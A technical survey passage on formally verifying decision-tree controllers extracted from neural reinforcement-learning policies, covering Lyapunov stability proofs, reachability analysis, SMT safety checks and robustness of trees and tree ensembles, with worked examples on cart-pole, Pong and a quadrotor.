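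The verified box is small compared with the range of states in normal use. The benchmark starts each variable anywhere within 0.05 of zero, and a box with a half-width of 0.03 fills about 13% of the volume of possible starting states. The verified region extends beyond the box, but an episode ends only when the pole tilts about 0.21 radians, seven times the box's half-width.

More importantly, Bastani and colleagues extracted the tree they proved stable from an iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), a classical method that computes a controller from a model of the plant. They did not use their neural network because neither it nor the tree extracted from it was stable. iLQR simulates a trajectory, approximates the dynamics along it with linear equations, finds the feedback that minimises a quadratic cost for those equations, and repeats from the improved trajectory. They used three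 such rounds and looked 50 steps ahead. The actions were now continuous, so the controller could push gently or not at all.

They defend the substitution by arguing that although iLQR needs a model, a stability proof needs one anyway. That is true, but the substitution removes the reason for extracting a tree. An engineer trains a network when classical methods do not work well enough, and here the classical method worked. When all four variables were within 0.05 of zero, the teacher was a single linear formula, computed once from the dynamics near the origin, rather than iLQR. The whole verified box lies inside that range, so the tree was imitating linear feedback there, and textbook methods can prove the stability of linear feedback directly. The experiment shows that sum-of-squares optimisation can handle a small tree with linear leaves, but it gives no evidence that a tree can establish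 the stability of a network.

A fairer test would start from a network with continuous actions and a reward that penalises distance from the target. The proof could still fail if the network kept oscillating, because a faithful tree ought to reproduce the oscillation. Since 2018, researchers have developed Lyapunov proofs that apply directly to neural controllers, as in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) and *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024).

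Two approximations separate the cart-pole proof from the simulated cart-pole, and one is the Taylor polynomial. Its error is tiny near the target. At 0.03 radians, the degree-5 polynomial for the sine is off by less than 10⁻¹⁴. A complete proof would still have to bound the error over the whole verified set or avoid it, and Bastani and colleagues mention both options. One can avoid it by treating the sine and cosine of the angle as two extra variables whose squares add up to 1, which helps turn the equations into polynomials.

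The other approximation is that the proof assumes the controller adjusts its action continuously, whereas a digital controller holds each action until its next step. For the plant ẋ = u, the feedback u = −Kx is stable in continuous time for every positive K. If the controller holds each action for 0.02 seconds, the state is multiplied by 1 − 0.02K at each step, so it diverges when K exceeds 100. Discrete-time proofs, such as those for x' = 1.2x + u, do not make this approximation.

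### Trajectories that leave the leaf

The proof for one leaf uses that leaf's formula everywhere, but the tree uses it only inside the leaf. Bastani and colleagues therefore take Ũ, the region of attraction under the leaf's formula alone, and state that the tree's region of attraction is the part of Ũ inside the leaf. This is not true in general, because a trajectory can start inside the leaf and leave it.

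Here is a counterexample in discrete time with two state variables. Inside the leaf, which consists of all states with x₁ between −1 and 1, let the closed loop be

x₁' = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂
x₂' = 0.5x₂

Under these equations alone, every starting state in the plane converges to zero, since x₂ halves at each step and x₁ then follows it to zero. The rule would therefore count the whole leaf as part of the region of attraction. But the state (0.9, 0.9) moves to (2.25, 0.45), which is outside the leaf, so another leaf now chooses the action. If the closed loop there doubles both variables at every step, the state never returns.

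Trajectories can also leave a leaf in continuous time, although they can no longer jump. Suppose the dynamics in the same leaf are ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 4x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂. Starting from (0.9, 0.9), x₁ would rise to 1.70 before falling, so the trajectory crosses the border at x₁ = 1, where another formula applies.

The repair is to use a level set that fits entirely inside the leaf. V falls along every trajectory in such a set, so the state cannot leave the set, and hence cannot leave the leaf. For V(x) = xᵀPx, the states with V ≤ ρ form an ellipsoid, and the largest value that the variable xᵢ takes on it is the square root of ρ(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. The ellipsoid stays within a border at distance t from zero if this value is at most t. The largest level that fits is therefore

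ρ' = min over the leaf's borders of t² / (P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

where i is the variable that the border tests. The proof then holds for the smaller of ρ' and the level ρ from the sum-of-squares program.

In the discrete example, one can choose P so that V falls by exactly ‖x‖² at each step, which means solving P − AᵀPA = I. The solution is

P ≈ [[1.33, 1.78], [1.78, 13.19]]

and (P⁻¹)₁₁ is about 0.914. Both borders are at distance 1, so ρ' ≈ 1.09. At (0.9, 0.9), V is about 14.6, far above this level, and the corrected proof rightly leaves that state out.

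The corrected set is safe but somewhat small. When x₁ = 0, the ellipse includes values of x₂ up to 0.29, but trajectories starting from any x₂ up to 0.5 stay inside the leaf. A different P can give a larger ellipse, and for a linear closed loop, finding the largest-volume ellipse that fits inside the leaf is again a convex problem.

The same check applies to the cart-pole result. The value ρ = 3.75 describes one leaf's formula, and a test in the tree separates this leaf from another. The box of 0.03 is part of the region of attraction if a level set contains the box and fits inside the leaf. Deciding this requires the matrix P and the test's threshold, and the paper gives neither.

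The size of the region a proof covers thus depends on where the tree puts its borders. If the nearest border limits the ellipsoid, halving that border's distance from zero shrinks the ellipsoid by half in every direction, which in four dimensions leaves a sixteenth of the volume. Bastani and colleagues suggest biasing the tree-learning algorithm towards tests farther from zero. Without such a bias, CART often chooses tests close to zero, because the data in a balancing task cluster around that target and the test that best separates the actions tends to run near it. If a border passes exactly through zero, no level set fits inside a single leaf, and the proof has to treat several leaves together.

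### One function for several leaves

A linear plant controlled by a tree with linear leaves is a piecewise-affine system. Each leaf has its own equation, ẋ = Aᵢx + bᵢ, which applies only inside that leaf. When all the bᵢ are zero, the simplest proof uses one quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx that decreases under every equation. Finding P is a convex problem. The condition is stricter than necessary because it requires V to decrease under each equation in the whole state space, including regions where the tree never uses that equation.

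Johansson and Rantzer (1996), in *Computation of Piecewise Quadratic Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, give an example in which no single quadratic function works. Their system is equivalent to the plant

ẋ₁ = −5x₁ − 4x₂ + 3u
ẋ₂ = −x₁ − 2x₂ + 21u

with the controller u = max(0, x₁). This controller is a network with one ReLU, and a tree with a single test at x₁ = 0 and the leaf formulas u = 0 and u = x₁ reproduces it exactly. The border passes through the target, so the one-leaf method cannot start.

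A function with a different quadratic formula on each side does work:

V = x₁² + 3x₂² if x₁ ≤ 0
V = 10x₁² + 3x₂² if x₁ > 0

On the left, V changes at the rate −10x₁² − 14x₁x₂ − 12x₂², and on the right at −40x₁² + 40x₁x₂ − 12x₂². Both rates are negative everywhere except at the origin, where they are zero. The formula for the left side would fail on the right because its value would rise at a rate of 96 at the state (1, 1).

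The two formulas must agree at the border, since otherwise V could jump up each time a trajectory crossed it. Here they differ by 9x₁², which is zero when x₁ is zero. In general, if the border consists of the states with cᵀx = 0, the two quadratic functions agree on it exactly when

Pⱼ = Pᵢ + cvᵀ + vcᵀ

for some vector v. Johansson and Rantzer build this condition into the form of V, so that the software searches only among continuous functions. They also give conditions for systems with switching rules under which V may jump down at a crossing but never up.

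To avoid asking too much of each formula, they add a term that uses the shape of the region. The plant x' = 1.2x + u shows the idea. In the right-hand leaf the closed loop is x' = 1.2x − 1, and V(x) = x² does not fall for every x. But the amount by which it falls in one step can be written as

x² − (1.2x − 1)² = 0.44(x − 1)(5 − x) + 0.24(5 − x)

Between 1 and 5, both terms on the right are positive, which proves that V falls there. Johansson and Rantzer let the software find the non-negative coefficients, such as 0.44 and 0.24. In higher dimensions, the method also multiplies together the inequalities that define a region. A tree provides these inequalities directly, since they are the tests on the path to each leaf.

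The method also covers leaves with constant terms and borders away from zero. One example has three regions, with borders at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1 and constant terms in the outer two. A controller that reaches its limits on both sides has this layout. The software found a separate quadratic function for each region.

Unlike a continuous controller such as a ReLU network, a tree can change its action abruptly at the border between two leaves. If both leaves push the state towards the border, the trajectory in continuous time slides along it. Johansson and Rantzer remark that V also falls during such sliding, but this does not follow from the conditions inside the leaves. Suppose the two leaves push x₁ towards zero at speed 1 from either side while x₂, which is positive, grows at speed 0.1. Then V = |x₁| + x₂ falls at a rate of 0.9 inside both leaves, but on the border x₁ stays at zero and V rises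 at a rate of 0.1. A proof must therefore rule out sliding or check separately that V falls during it.

In discrete time the state jumps over borders instead of crossing them, and the requirement changes. Mignone, Ferrari-Trecate and Morari (2000), in *Stability and Stabilization of Piecewise Affine and Hybrid Systems*, show that V then no longer has to be continuous. It is enough that V falls from each state to the next, whichever leaves the two states are in. For leaves without constant terms, this gives one condition for each pair of leaves between which the state can move in one step:

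AᵢᵀPⱼAᵢ − Pᵢ is negative definite

meaning that xᵀ(AᵢᵀPⱼAᵢ − Pᵢ)x is negative for every x except zero. The number of pairs can be very large. VIPER's half-cheetah tree has 4,879 leaves, which makes almost 24 million ordered pairs. Most of them would drop out if each leaf led to only a few others, but an analyst would first have to work out which ones remain, and the half-cheetah's dynamics are not linear to begin with.

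A failed search does not show that the tree is unstable. A search over more flexible functions may succeed. Cutting a leaf region in two adds flexibility because V can then have a different formula on each part, while the tree's actions stay the same. However, no procedure can settle every case. *Automatic Synthesis of Piecewise Linear Quadratic Invariants for Programs* recalls that it is undecidable whether all trajectories of a piecewise-affine system converge.

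### Extending the proof outwards

The most ambitious approach is to find a single function for the whole tree. Another is to prove convergence near the target first, and then show that trajectories from farther away reach the proven set. Bastani and colleagues point to LQR-trees, a method that Tedrake and three co-authors published in 2010, in which the "tree" is a branching set of trajectories rather than a decision tree. The method starts with a linear controller at the target and a sum-of-squares proof of its region of attraction. It then picks a state outside that region, plans a trajectory from there into the region, and computes a controller that keeps the plant close to the trajectory. A further proof establishes a funnel, which is a set of states around the trajectory from which the controller brings the plant into the region already covered. Repeating these steps extends the funnels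 over more of the state space.

The same approach is harder to apply to a surrogate tree. The LQR-trees method builds a new controller for each funnel, and that controller can be chosen to make verification easy. A surrogate tree's actions are already fixed, so the analyst has to find funnels for a controller that wasn't designed to be easy to verify.

Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani, in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, combine a learned controller with a linear one. Their example is an inverted pendulum beside a wall that it can bounce off. Near the upright position, the linear controller provably stabilises the pendulum. The learned controller, which can be a ReLU network or a decision tree, only has to bring the pendulum into that region, and their algorithm computes the states from which it succeeds. Switching to a linear controller also avoids the limit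 on constant leaves. On x' = 1.2x + u, the two-leaf tree brings the state into the interval from −1 to 1, and if a controller with u = −0.7x takes over there, the state converges to zero.

Their approach also allows for states that neither reach the goal nor leave the permitted range, and they found such states with neural controllers. A tree can have the same fault. Suppose a badly fitted leaf outputs u = 1 − 0.7x between 1.5 and 2.5 on the example plant. The closed loop there is x' = 0.5x + 1, so every state in the leaf converges to 2 and stays there. A proof for the leaf around zero would still be correct, but it would not reveal that these states never reach zero. Such resting points are easy to find when the plant and the tree's leaves are linear. For each leaf, the analyst solves x = Aᵢx + bᵢ and checks whether the solution lies inside that leaf. This check does not detect trajectories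 that cycle among several leaves.

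## Following the reachable states over time

A Lyapunov proof establishes where the state ends up, but engineers often also need to know whether the state stays within limits on the way there. For example, a drone must not hit a wall before its controller steadies it.

Safety of this kind depends on the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can be in at a given time after starting from a given set of states. A tree is safe for n steps if no reachable set up to step n contains a forbidden state. An analyst can prove this by having a solver search for a trajectory that reaches a forbidden state, or by computing sets that enclose the reachable sets.

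### Writing the closed loop as constraints

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a list of constraints on unknown numbers and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. To check safety, the analyst writes constraints that describe an unsafe trajectory. Any solution is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists establishes safety.

Suppose the claim is that the three-leaf tree on the plant x' = 1.2x + u never lets the state leave the interval from −0.6 to 0.6 once it is inside. A violation would have to satisfy all of these constraints:

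−0.6 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.6
if x₀ ≤ −0.5, then x₁ = 1.2x₀ + 1
if −0.5 < x₀ ≤ 0.5, then x₁ = 1.2x₀
if x₀ > 0.5, then x₁ = 1.2x₀ − 1
x₁ < −0.6 or x₁ > 0.6

There is no solution, because the three leaves only produce values of x₁ from 0.28 to 0.4, from −0.6 to 0.6 and from −0.4 to −0.28. Checking one step proves the claim for all time, since the state after each step is still inside the interval. A set with this property is called an inductive invariant. When no invariant is known, the analyst adds another copy of the three leaf constraints for each further step, and the proof covers only the steps included.

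Bastani and colleagues used this method on a toy version of Pong because they had no equations for the Atari game. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player loses if it misses the 8-unit paddle at the bottom edge. The ball's vertical speed is constant and at least 1, so a ball that starts in the upper half and hits the paddle returns to the upper half within 40 steps. If the solver can prove that the ball always returns, the same argument applies after each return, so the player never loses.

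The paper's formula joins the constraints for the different regions with "or", but it should use "and", as in the example above. A state outside a region automatically satisfies that region's if-then constraint, so "or" would permit any next state.

VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes from a network, and the tree played perfectly in tests. But the solver Z3 found a counterexample, in which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss a ball that started close to the side of the screen. The network did not make this mistake. Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample and found two repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action where the old choice had been clearly poor, and the other made the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, and each check took just under five seconds.

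Bastani and colleagues' proof for cart-pole was weaker. The tree had to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right, starting with all four variables within 0.05 of zero. They replaced the nonlinear equations with a linear approximation and, lacking an invariant, limited the claim to ten steps, or 0.2 seconds at the benchmark's usual 0.02 seconds per step. Z3 proved it in 1.5 seconds. They suggest extending the proof to the original equations by enclosing the true dynamics between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds.

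### Pushing a set of states through the loop

The alternative is to compute the sets themselves, repeating four operations at every step:

1. Cut the current set along the borders of the tree's leaf regions.
2. Apply the dynamics to each piece, using that leaf's action.
3. Enclose each result in a shape that is easy to store.
4. Check whether any of these shapes overlaps the forbidden states.

Suppose x starts anywhere between 0 and 1 under the three-leaf tree. The border at 0.5 cuts this interval in two. In the lower piece the action is 0, so the next state lies between 0 and 0.6. In the upper piece the action is −1, so the next state lies between −0.4 and 0.2. Together these cover the interval from −0.4 to 0.6. Over the next three steps its lower end moves to −0.48, −0.58 and −0.6, while its upper end stays at 0.6.

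Schilling and colleagues extended the method to plants that move continuously while the tree updates its action at fixed intervals. For each interval, they compute one enclosure of the states at the end, which the next step starts from, and another of all the states in between. The second is needed because a violation can occur between updates. A cart at position 0 with a speed of 1 and a constant acceleration of −2 is back at 0 after one time unit, but halfway through it was at 0.25. Checking only the states at the updates would miss a collision with a wall at 0.2. Schilling and colleagues represent these sets with Taylor models, each a polynomial with an interval that bounds its error.

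### Why the enclosures and the number of pieces grow

An enclosure contains every reachable state and usually some that the plant cannot reach. This over-approximation can build up from step to step.

Suppose the dynamics rotate a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees per step, and the starting set is a square with its sides along the axes. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it has twice the area. The next step rotates the whole box, including states the system cannot reach. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

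Zonotopes avoid this error. A zonotope has a centre and a list of directions, and it contains every point reachable from the centre by moving up to a fixed distance forwards or backwards along each direction. A linear map turns one zonotope exactly into another, so a zonotope can represent the rotated square exactly. Zonotopes are harder to split at the leaf borders. Cutting a box at a threshold gives two boxes, but cutting the tilted square through its centre gives two triangles. A triangle is not a zonotope because it has no centre of symmetry, so the analysis must enclose it in a larger zonotope. König and colleagues used boxes for the cart-pole, where the trees switch actions often, and zonotopes for the mountain car, where position and velocity strongly affect each other.

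The cuts also increase the number of pieces. If a tree has ℓ leaves and every piece overlaps all of their regions at every step, one set becomes ℓᵏ sets after k steps. With three leaves, 25 steps could produce about 850 billion pieces. The actual number is usually far smaller, because most sets lie in one or two leaf regions, and a set needs no cut if all the leaves it overlaps have the same action. In Schilling and colleagues' experience, the effort depends mainly on how often the reachable states lie on both sides of a border, not on the tree's size. Their program benefits from using the tree's structure. When they tried a general tool for systems that switch between equations on a cart-pole problem, it analysed four control periods in 22 seconds and got stuck in the fifth, where the first cut was needed.

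Over-approximation and cutting make each other worse. An enclosure that is slightly too large can cross a border that the true set does not reach, which creates an extra piece with the wrong action. König and colleagues found that the median excess for single cart-pole steps was at most 0.02% of the box's width, but these small errors added up. For 18 trees, they took the part of the starting box that led to the first apparent violation, divided it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each separately. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step at which the larger one had failed.

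Splitting the starting set is the standard remedy, but halving the range of every variable already gives 16 boxes in four dimensions and 64 in six. Marzari and colleagues say this need for splitting limits how far multi-step verification in general can scale.

Sadraddini and colleagues avoid cuts by expanding single trajectories. On the one-dimensional plant, the three-leaf tree takes the state from 3 to 0.02 in five steps. All starting states between 2.83 and 3.23 pass through the same leaves in the same order and end within 0.6 of zero, so one simulated run proves the whole interval safe. In higher dimensions, a linear program finds a zonotope of such states around the trajectory. The algorithm then simulates from another unclassified state, and gradually maps the safe and unsafe starts. They applied it to trees that VIPER had extracted for the pendulum beside a wall, but the network behind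 those trees was too large for the algorithm.

### Proofs for unlimited time

A proof for n steps does not cover step n + 1, but the interval example shows how an analyst can extend a proof to all later steps. After four steps the state lies between −0.6 and 0.6, and a fifth step produces no state outside that interval. Later steps cannot produce one either, so from every start between 0 and 1 the state always stays between −0.6 and 1. The computation has reached a fixpoint, meaning that another step adds no new states.

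Schilling and colleagues obtained such a proof for the three-leaf cart-pole tree described in the first section. They started from the benchmark's range of states and added a second box in which the pole swings up to four times as fast. They followed the system for 25 control periods, or half a time unit, and reached a fixpoint for the angle and angular velocity. This proves that the tree keeps the pole within 0.06 radians of upright forever.

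The fixpoint leaves out the cart's position and velocity. This is valid for a claim about the pole, because the tree does not test them and they do not affect the pole's motion. However, a benchmark episode also ends when the cart moves 2.4 units from the centre, and the proof does not rule that out.

Schilling and colleagues proved that, when there is no limit on how long the system runs, it is undecidable whether a tree-controlled system reaches its goal and avoids its forbidden states, even if the dynamics simply add the action to the state. Their proof constructs a tree that runs a computer program. Two state variables serve as counters and a third holds the current line number. The tree's tests select the instruction on that line, and the leaf's action changes a counter or jumps to another line. The system reaches its goal exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can decide for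 every program whether it stops.

The problem becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited. An algorithm can follow one trajectory at a time with little memory, but this may take a very long time, because a limit of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write.

Practical difficulties arise well before these theoretical limits. The cart-pole proof assumes the pole starts almost upright. In a preliminary attempt, Schilling and colleagues could not verify a tree that has to swing the pole up from a hanging position.

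### A tree and a network on the same quadrotor

A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, allows a direct comparison between verifying a network and verifying a tree distilled from it. *Verisig* (2018) verified the network, which had two hidden layers of 20 units and chose among eight actions. The drone started up to 0.05 metres from its planned path in each horizontal direction and had to stay within 0.32 metres of the path for 30 steps. The method rewrites each unit as a differential equation, then analyses the network and the drone together with a general reachability tool. To limit over-approximation, the researchers divided the starting square into 16 smaller ones, which took between 10 and 59 minutes each to verify, about 7.5 hours in total.

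Schilling and colleagues trained a 177-node decision tree on 500 of the network's state-action pairs. They verified that the tree follows the path safely from anywhere in the starting square, without dividing the square. Verification took 6.5 minutes according to the paper's text, but 84 seconds according to its table. Even the longer time is about one seventieth of the total time for the network.

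That ratio probably overstates the advantage of trees. The two analyses used different software, published about five years apart, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that early methods for networks often had large over-approximation errors. Much of the network's verification time came from having to follow every possible sequence of its eight separate actions, and a tree with eight actions has the same problem. Schilling and colleagues also don't report how often the tree agrees with the network. They trained the tree by plain imitation on a small sample, so the two may fly differently.

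### Rare failures and retraining

Six cart-pole trees earned near-perfect rewards, but König and colleagues could not prove them safe for 200 steps. Three of the six came from VIPER. All six passed for 10 steps, so a ten-step proof does little to distinguish safe trees from unsafe ones.

For one of the VIPER trees, only 12 of 10⁸ randomly sampled starts led to a failure within 200 steps, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start. König and colleagues extracted 21 trees with VIPER, most of them with lower rewards than this one, and found real failures in 20.

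The VESPA framework uses the verifier's counterexamples to retrain a tree. When a box of reachable states leaves the safe set, the program traces the violating part back through the recorded actions (ten steps for the cart-pole). This gives a region of earlier states from which a better tree might still recover. Half of the new training episodes start in such regions and the rest start in the usual starting states. The program then verifies the retrained tree and, on the cart-pole, keeps it if the proof covers at least as many steps as before.

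König and colleagues tested this loop on trees they had trained directly by reinforcement learning, without a network to imitate. They compared it with an otherwise identical loop that used only the usual starting states.

| | Before retraining | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: mean verified steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: mean reward (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
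| Mountain car: runs with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car: mean reward | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On the cart-pole, repeated retraining and verification achieved about three quarters of the gain even without counterexamples. With counterexamples, the trees reached a mean of at least 85.1 verified steps after two rounds instead of ten. The true difference may be larger, because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 cart-pole runs with counterexamples and 26 of the 48 without, and the step counts for those runs are only lower bounds. No cart-pole tree was verified for all 200 steps.

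The longer proofs for the cart-pole trees also came with lower rewards. König and colleagues suggest this is because the retraining episodes ended at step 200, while the reward counts up to 500 steps.

On the mountain car, a proof means that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every starting position in the benchmark. The researchers divided the range of positions into 16,384 intervals and verified each one separately. An earlier proof by Schilling and colleagues covered about 30% of the range. In this task, a failed proof was also good evidence of a real fault. In a coarser check of the original trees, 98.6% of the intervals without a proof contained a starting position from which the car missed the goal.

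Each round of this kind of retraining can make the tree a worse surrogate for the network, because it rewards the tree for performing well rather than for agreeing with the network.

### Grouping states with predicates

Predicate abstraction can prove safety for unlimited time without following the sets step by step. The analyst chooses a finite list of true-or-false statements about the state, called predicates, and groups together all states for which the same statements are true. The software draws an arrow from one group to another if the controller takes at least one state in the first group to a state in the second. If no path of arrows leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the controller never reaches an unsafe state.

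For the three-leaf tree, suppose the state starts within 4 of zero and is unsafe beyond 6. The predicates |x| ≤ 5.5 and |x| ≤ 6 allow a path to the unsafe group, because 5.5 moves to 5.6 and 6 moves to 6.2. This path is spurious, meaning that no real trajectory follows it, because a state that starts within 4 of zero never gets as far as 5.5. Adding the predicate |x| < 5 removes the path, because states within 5 of zero always stay there. The software can search for such refinements automatically until it either proves safety or finds a real path to an unsafe state.

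In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues applied this method to tree ensembles, which add up the scores of several trees and choose the action with the highest total. They found the arrows with Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles, which was at least ten times faster than the general solvers Z3 and Gurobi in all but the smallest problems. In several cases they verified an ensemble, sometimes within seconds, when the analysis of the network it imitated had not finished after 12 hours. In one test, however, they proved that ensembles distilled from an unsafe robot controller were safe, because the ensembles turned in the last step before a wall, where the network drove on.

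## Measuring how robust the tree's decisions are

The stability and safety proofs above all require equations for the plant. When those equations are unavailable, as with Atari Pong, an analyst can still measure how far the measured state would have to change before the tree chose a different action. This distance is the pointwise robustness ε from the first section. Bastani and colleagues studied it mainly because it requires no model of the dynamics.

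### The distance to another action

When every test uses one variable, a short calculation gives the exact value. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, describe it as follows:

1. Find each leaf's box by following the tests from the root.
2. For each leaf with a different action, work out how far each variable must move to enter the box, counting zero if it is already in range. The largest of these distances is the distance to the leaf.
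3. Take the smallest distance over all those leaves.

Step 2 uses the largest distance rather than the sum because all the variables can change at once.

Suppose a tree chooses action A if x₁ ≤ 2. Otherwise, it chooses B if x₂ ≤ 1 and C if not. At the state (1.5, 0.2), the action is A. Reaching B's leaf requires raising x₁ by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. Reaching C's leaf requires raising x₁ by 0.5 and x₂ by 0.8, so the distance is 0.8. The pointwise robustness is therefore 0.5. If B's leaf also output A, the robustness would be 0.8, because crossing a border matters only if the action changes.

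Bastani and colleagues instead solve a linear program for each leaf. They print it as a maximisation over ε, but it should be a minimisation, because a larger ε only loosens the constraints and the maximum would be infinite. The thresholds on right-hand branches also need their signs reversed. With one-variable tests, the program gives the same answer as the steps above but takes longer. It becomes necessary when tests are oblique, because the leaf regions are then no longer boxes.

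Using one ε for all variables mixes their units. Schilling and colleagues' three-leaf cart-pole tree pushes right when the pole is upright and at rest. It would push left if the measured angle fell to −0.014 or the measured angular velocity to −0.201, so the robustness is 0.014, the smaller of the two distances. Suppose, though, that the angle sensor is accurate to 0.002 and the angular velocity sensor only to 0.1. Changing the decision would then take an angle error of seven times that sensor's usual error, but an angular velocity error of only about twice the usual. Dividing each distance by the sensor's accuracy before taking the maximum and minimum puts the variables on a common scale.

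### The Pong comparison

Bastani and colleagues computed the robustness of their 769-node Pong tree at five random states. Each computation took just under 2.9 seconds, and the robustness values ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. The much larger DAgger tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

They then analysed a neural network at the same five states with Reluplex, a verification tool from 2017. Reluplex can only check one value of ε at a time, so they ran it four times per state to find the robustness to within 0.1, whereas they had computed the tree's to within 0.00001. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

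This is good evidence that a tree of this size is quick to check and that the time hardly depends on the state. It is weaker evidence about the advantage of trees over networks, because the tree was not extracted from the network it was compared with. The network that VIPER imitated takes images as input, so Bastani and colleagues trained a second network on the tree's input variables for Reluplex to analyse. The robustness values computed for the tree therefore don't apply to either network. Verification tools for networks have also improved greatly since 2017.

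The comparison by Jain and colleagues in the previous section is fairer, because each ensemble imitated the network it was compared with, and because the network verifier, Marabou, was newer. However, that comparison was about safety rather than robustness.

### Why ensembles are harder

An ensemble can be robust even when most of its trees are not, because the errors that change individual trees' decisions may not be able to occur together. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that decide by majority. At x₁ = 11 all three vote +1, and x₁ can change by up to 2. One tree switches to −1 if x₁ is at most 10, another switches if x₁ is above 12, and the third does not switch within this range. The ensemble is robust because no value of x₁ makes the first two trees switch together.

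An exact method therefore has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree. With 50 trees of 32 leaves each, there are about 10⁷⁵ combinations, and the problem is NP-complete in general. However, most combinations are impossible because their boxes do not overlap. Chen and colleagues show that with K trees of n leaves and d variables, the work is at most proportional to (2Kn)ᵈ. For the cart-pole's four variables, this bound is about 10¹⁴ for the same ensemble. That is still too many to list, but ensembles for plants with few variables are much easier than the general case.

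Veritas, the solver that Jain and colleagues used, searches the combinations without listing them all. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes it as a best-first search. The search starts with the box of all permitted changes to the state. At each step, it takes a tree whose leaf has not yet been chosen and creates a smaller box for each leaf the state could reach. It gives each box an optimistic score, which adds the values of the leaves already chosen to the best value still reachable in every other tree. It then continues from the box with the best score.

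In the three-tree example, the starting box runs from 9 to 13. Two trees could each vote −1 somewhere in it, so the votes don't yet rule out a change of decision. Splitting on the tree with the threshold at 10 gives two boxes. Between 9 and 10, that tree votes −1 but the other two must vote +1. Between 10 and 13, it votes +1 and only one other tree can vote −1. Neither box can produce a majority for −1, so one split is enough to prove robustness. If time runs out before the search ends, the best remaining score is still a valid bound.

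When a controller has three or more actions and one wrong action is especially dangerous, an analyst may want to know whether a measurement error could lead to that action. Older methods compare the action with each alternative separately, but it can beat each alternative at some input without beating them all at the same input. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) gives an example in which one action scores 15 against 6 and 18 at one input, and 16 against 20 and 8 at another. On six real datasets, separate comparisons left between 7% and 30% of such questions unresolved. The paper extends Veritas to consider all the actions together. Separate comparisons are still enough for pointwise robustness, because the controller's choice changes as soon as any alternative beats the current action.

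Another approach is to train ensembles that are easy to verify. Calzavara and colleagues require thresholds on the same variable in different trees to differ by more than twice the permitted error. An error can then push a variable across only one threshold, so the analyst can check the trees separately and combine the results in polynomial time. The restriction reduces accuracy somewhat. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends the method to boosted trees, which are trained in sequence, each correcting the mistakes of those before it.

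### Which states to test

Researchers usually summarise robustness as the share of test states at which the decision stays the same despite a given error. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, measured it for ensembles of 25 trees that predict whether two vehicles will collide. Increasing the tree depth from 5 to 15 raised accuracy from 85.7% to 92.9% but lowered the share of test samples with a correct and robust prediction from 65.5% to 35.1%. A deeper surrogate tree may likewise imitate its network more closely but be less robust, because it has more borders.

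Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues object in *Beyond Robustness* that this share depends on which states happen to be in the test set. They draw two sets of ten points that differ only by small shifts. The same tree is 90% accurate on both but robust at seven points in one set and only four in the other, because more of that set's points lie near a border.

Their alternative is resilience. A decision is resilient at a state if it is robust there and errors of the permitted size also cannot change the decision at any other state within a chosen distance. They also require the decision at the test state to be correct, but correctness in this sense has no direct counterpart for a controller.

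The difference between robustness and resilience can be large. On a dataset for diagnosing faults in electric motors, one tree was robust at 93.3% of test points but could be proved resilient at only 39.9%. The gap came from real failures rather than the proof method, since sampling 100 neighbours of each test point revealed a failure at or near about 60% of the points.

If errors can affect all variables at once, checking resilience requires no new algorithm. A neighbour at distance η, measured with an error of δ, appears at most η + δ from the original state, so the decision is resilient if the pointwise robustness is at least η + δ. In the example with actions A, B and C, the robustness of 0.5 at (1.5, 0.2) means that every state within 0.2 of that point tolerates errors of up to 0.3. A list of robustness values is therefore more informative than the share of states that pass at one chosen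 ε.

Calzavara and colleagues consider errors that affect only a limited number of variables, which take more work to analyze. Their analysis uses only the tree and no test data. For each leaf, it records which states reach the leaf when measured correctly and which can reach it through an error. A state is unstable if an error can move it from the leaf it normally reaches to one with a different decision.

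One example is a tree that first tests whether x₁ ≤ 10. If so, the decision changes at x₂ = 5, and otherwise at x₂ = 8. One variable at a time can be wrong by up to 1. The unstable states form a band around each of these two borders, plus a band around x₁ = 10 for x₂ between 5 and 8. Elsewhere along x₁ = 10, the decision is the same on both sides. The analysis took less than a second for single trees up to depth 15, but about 16 minutes for an ensemble of 17 trees.

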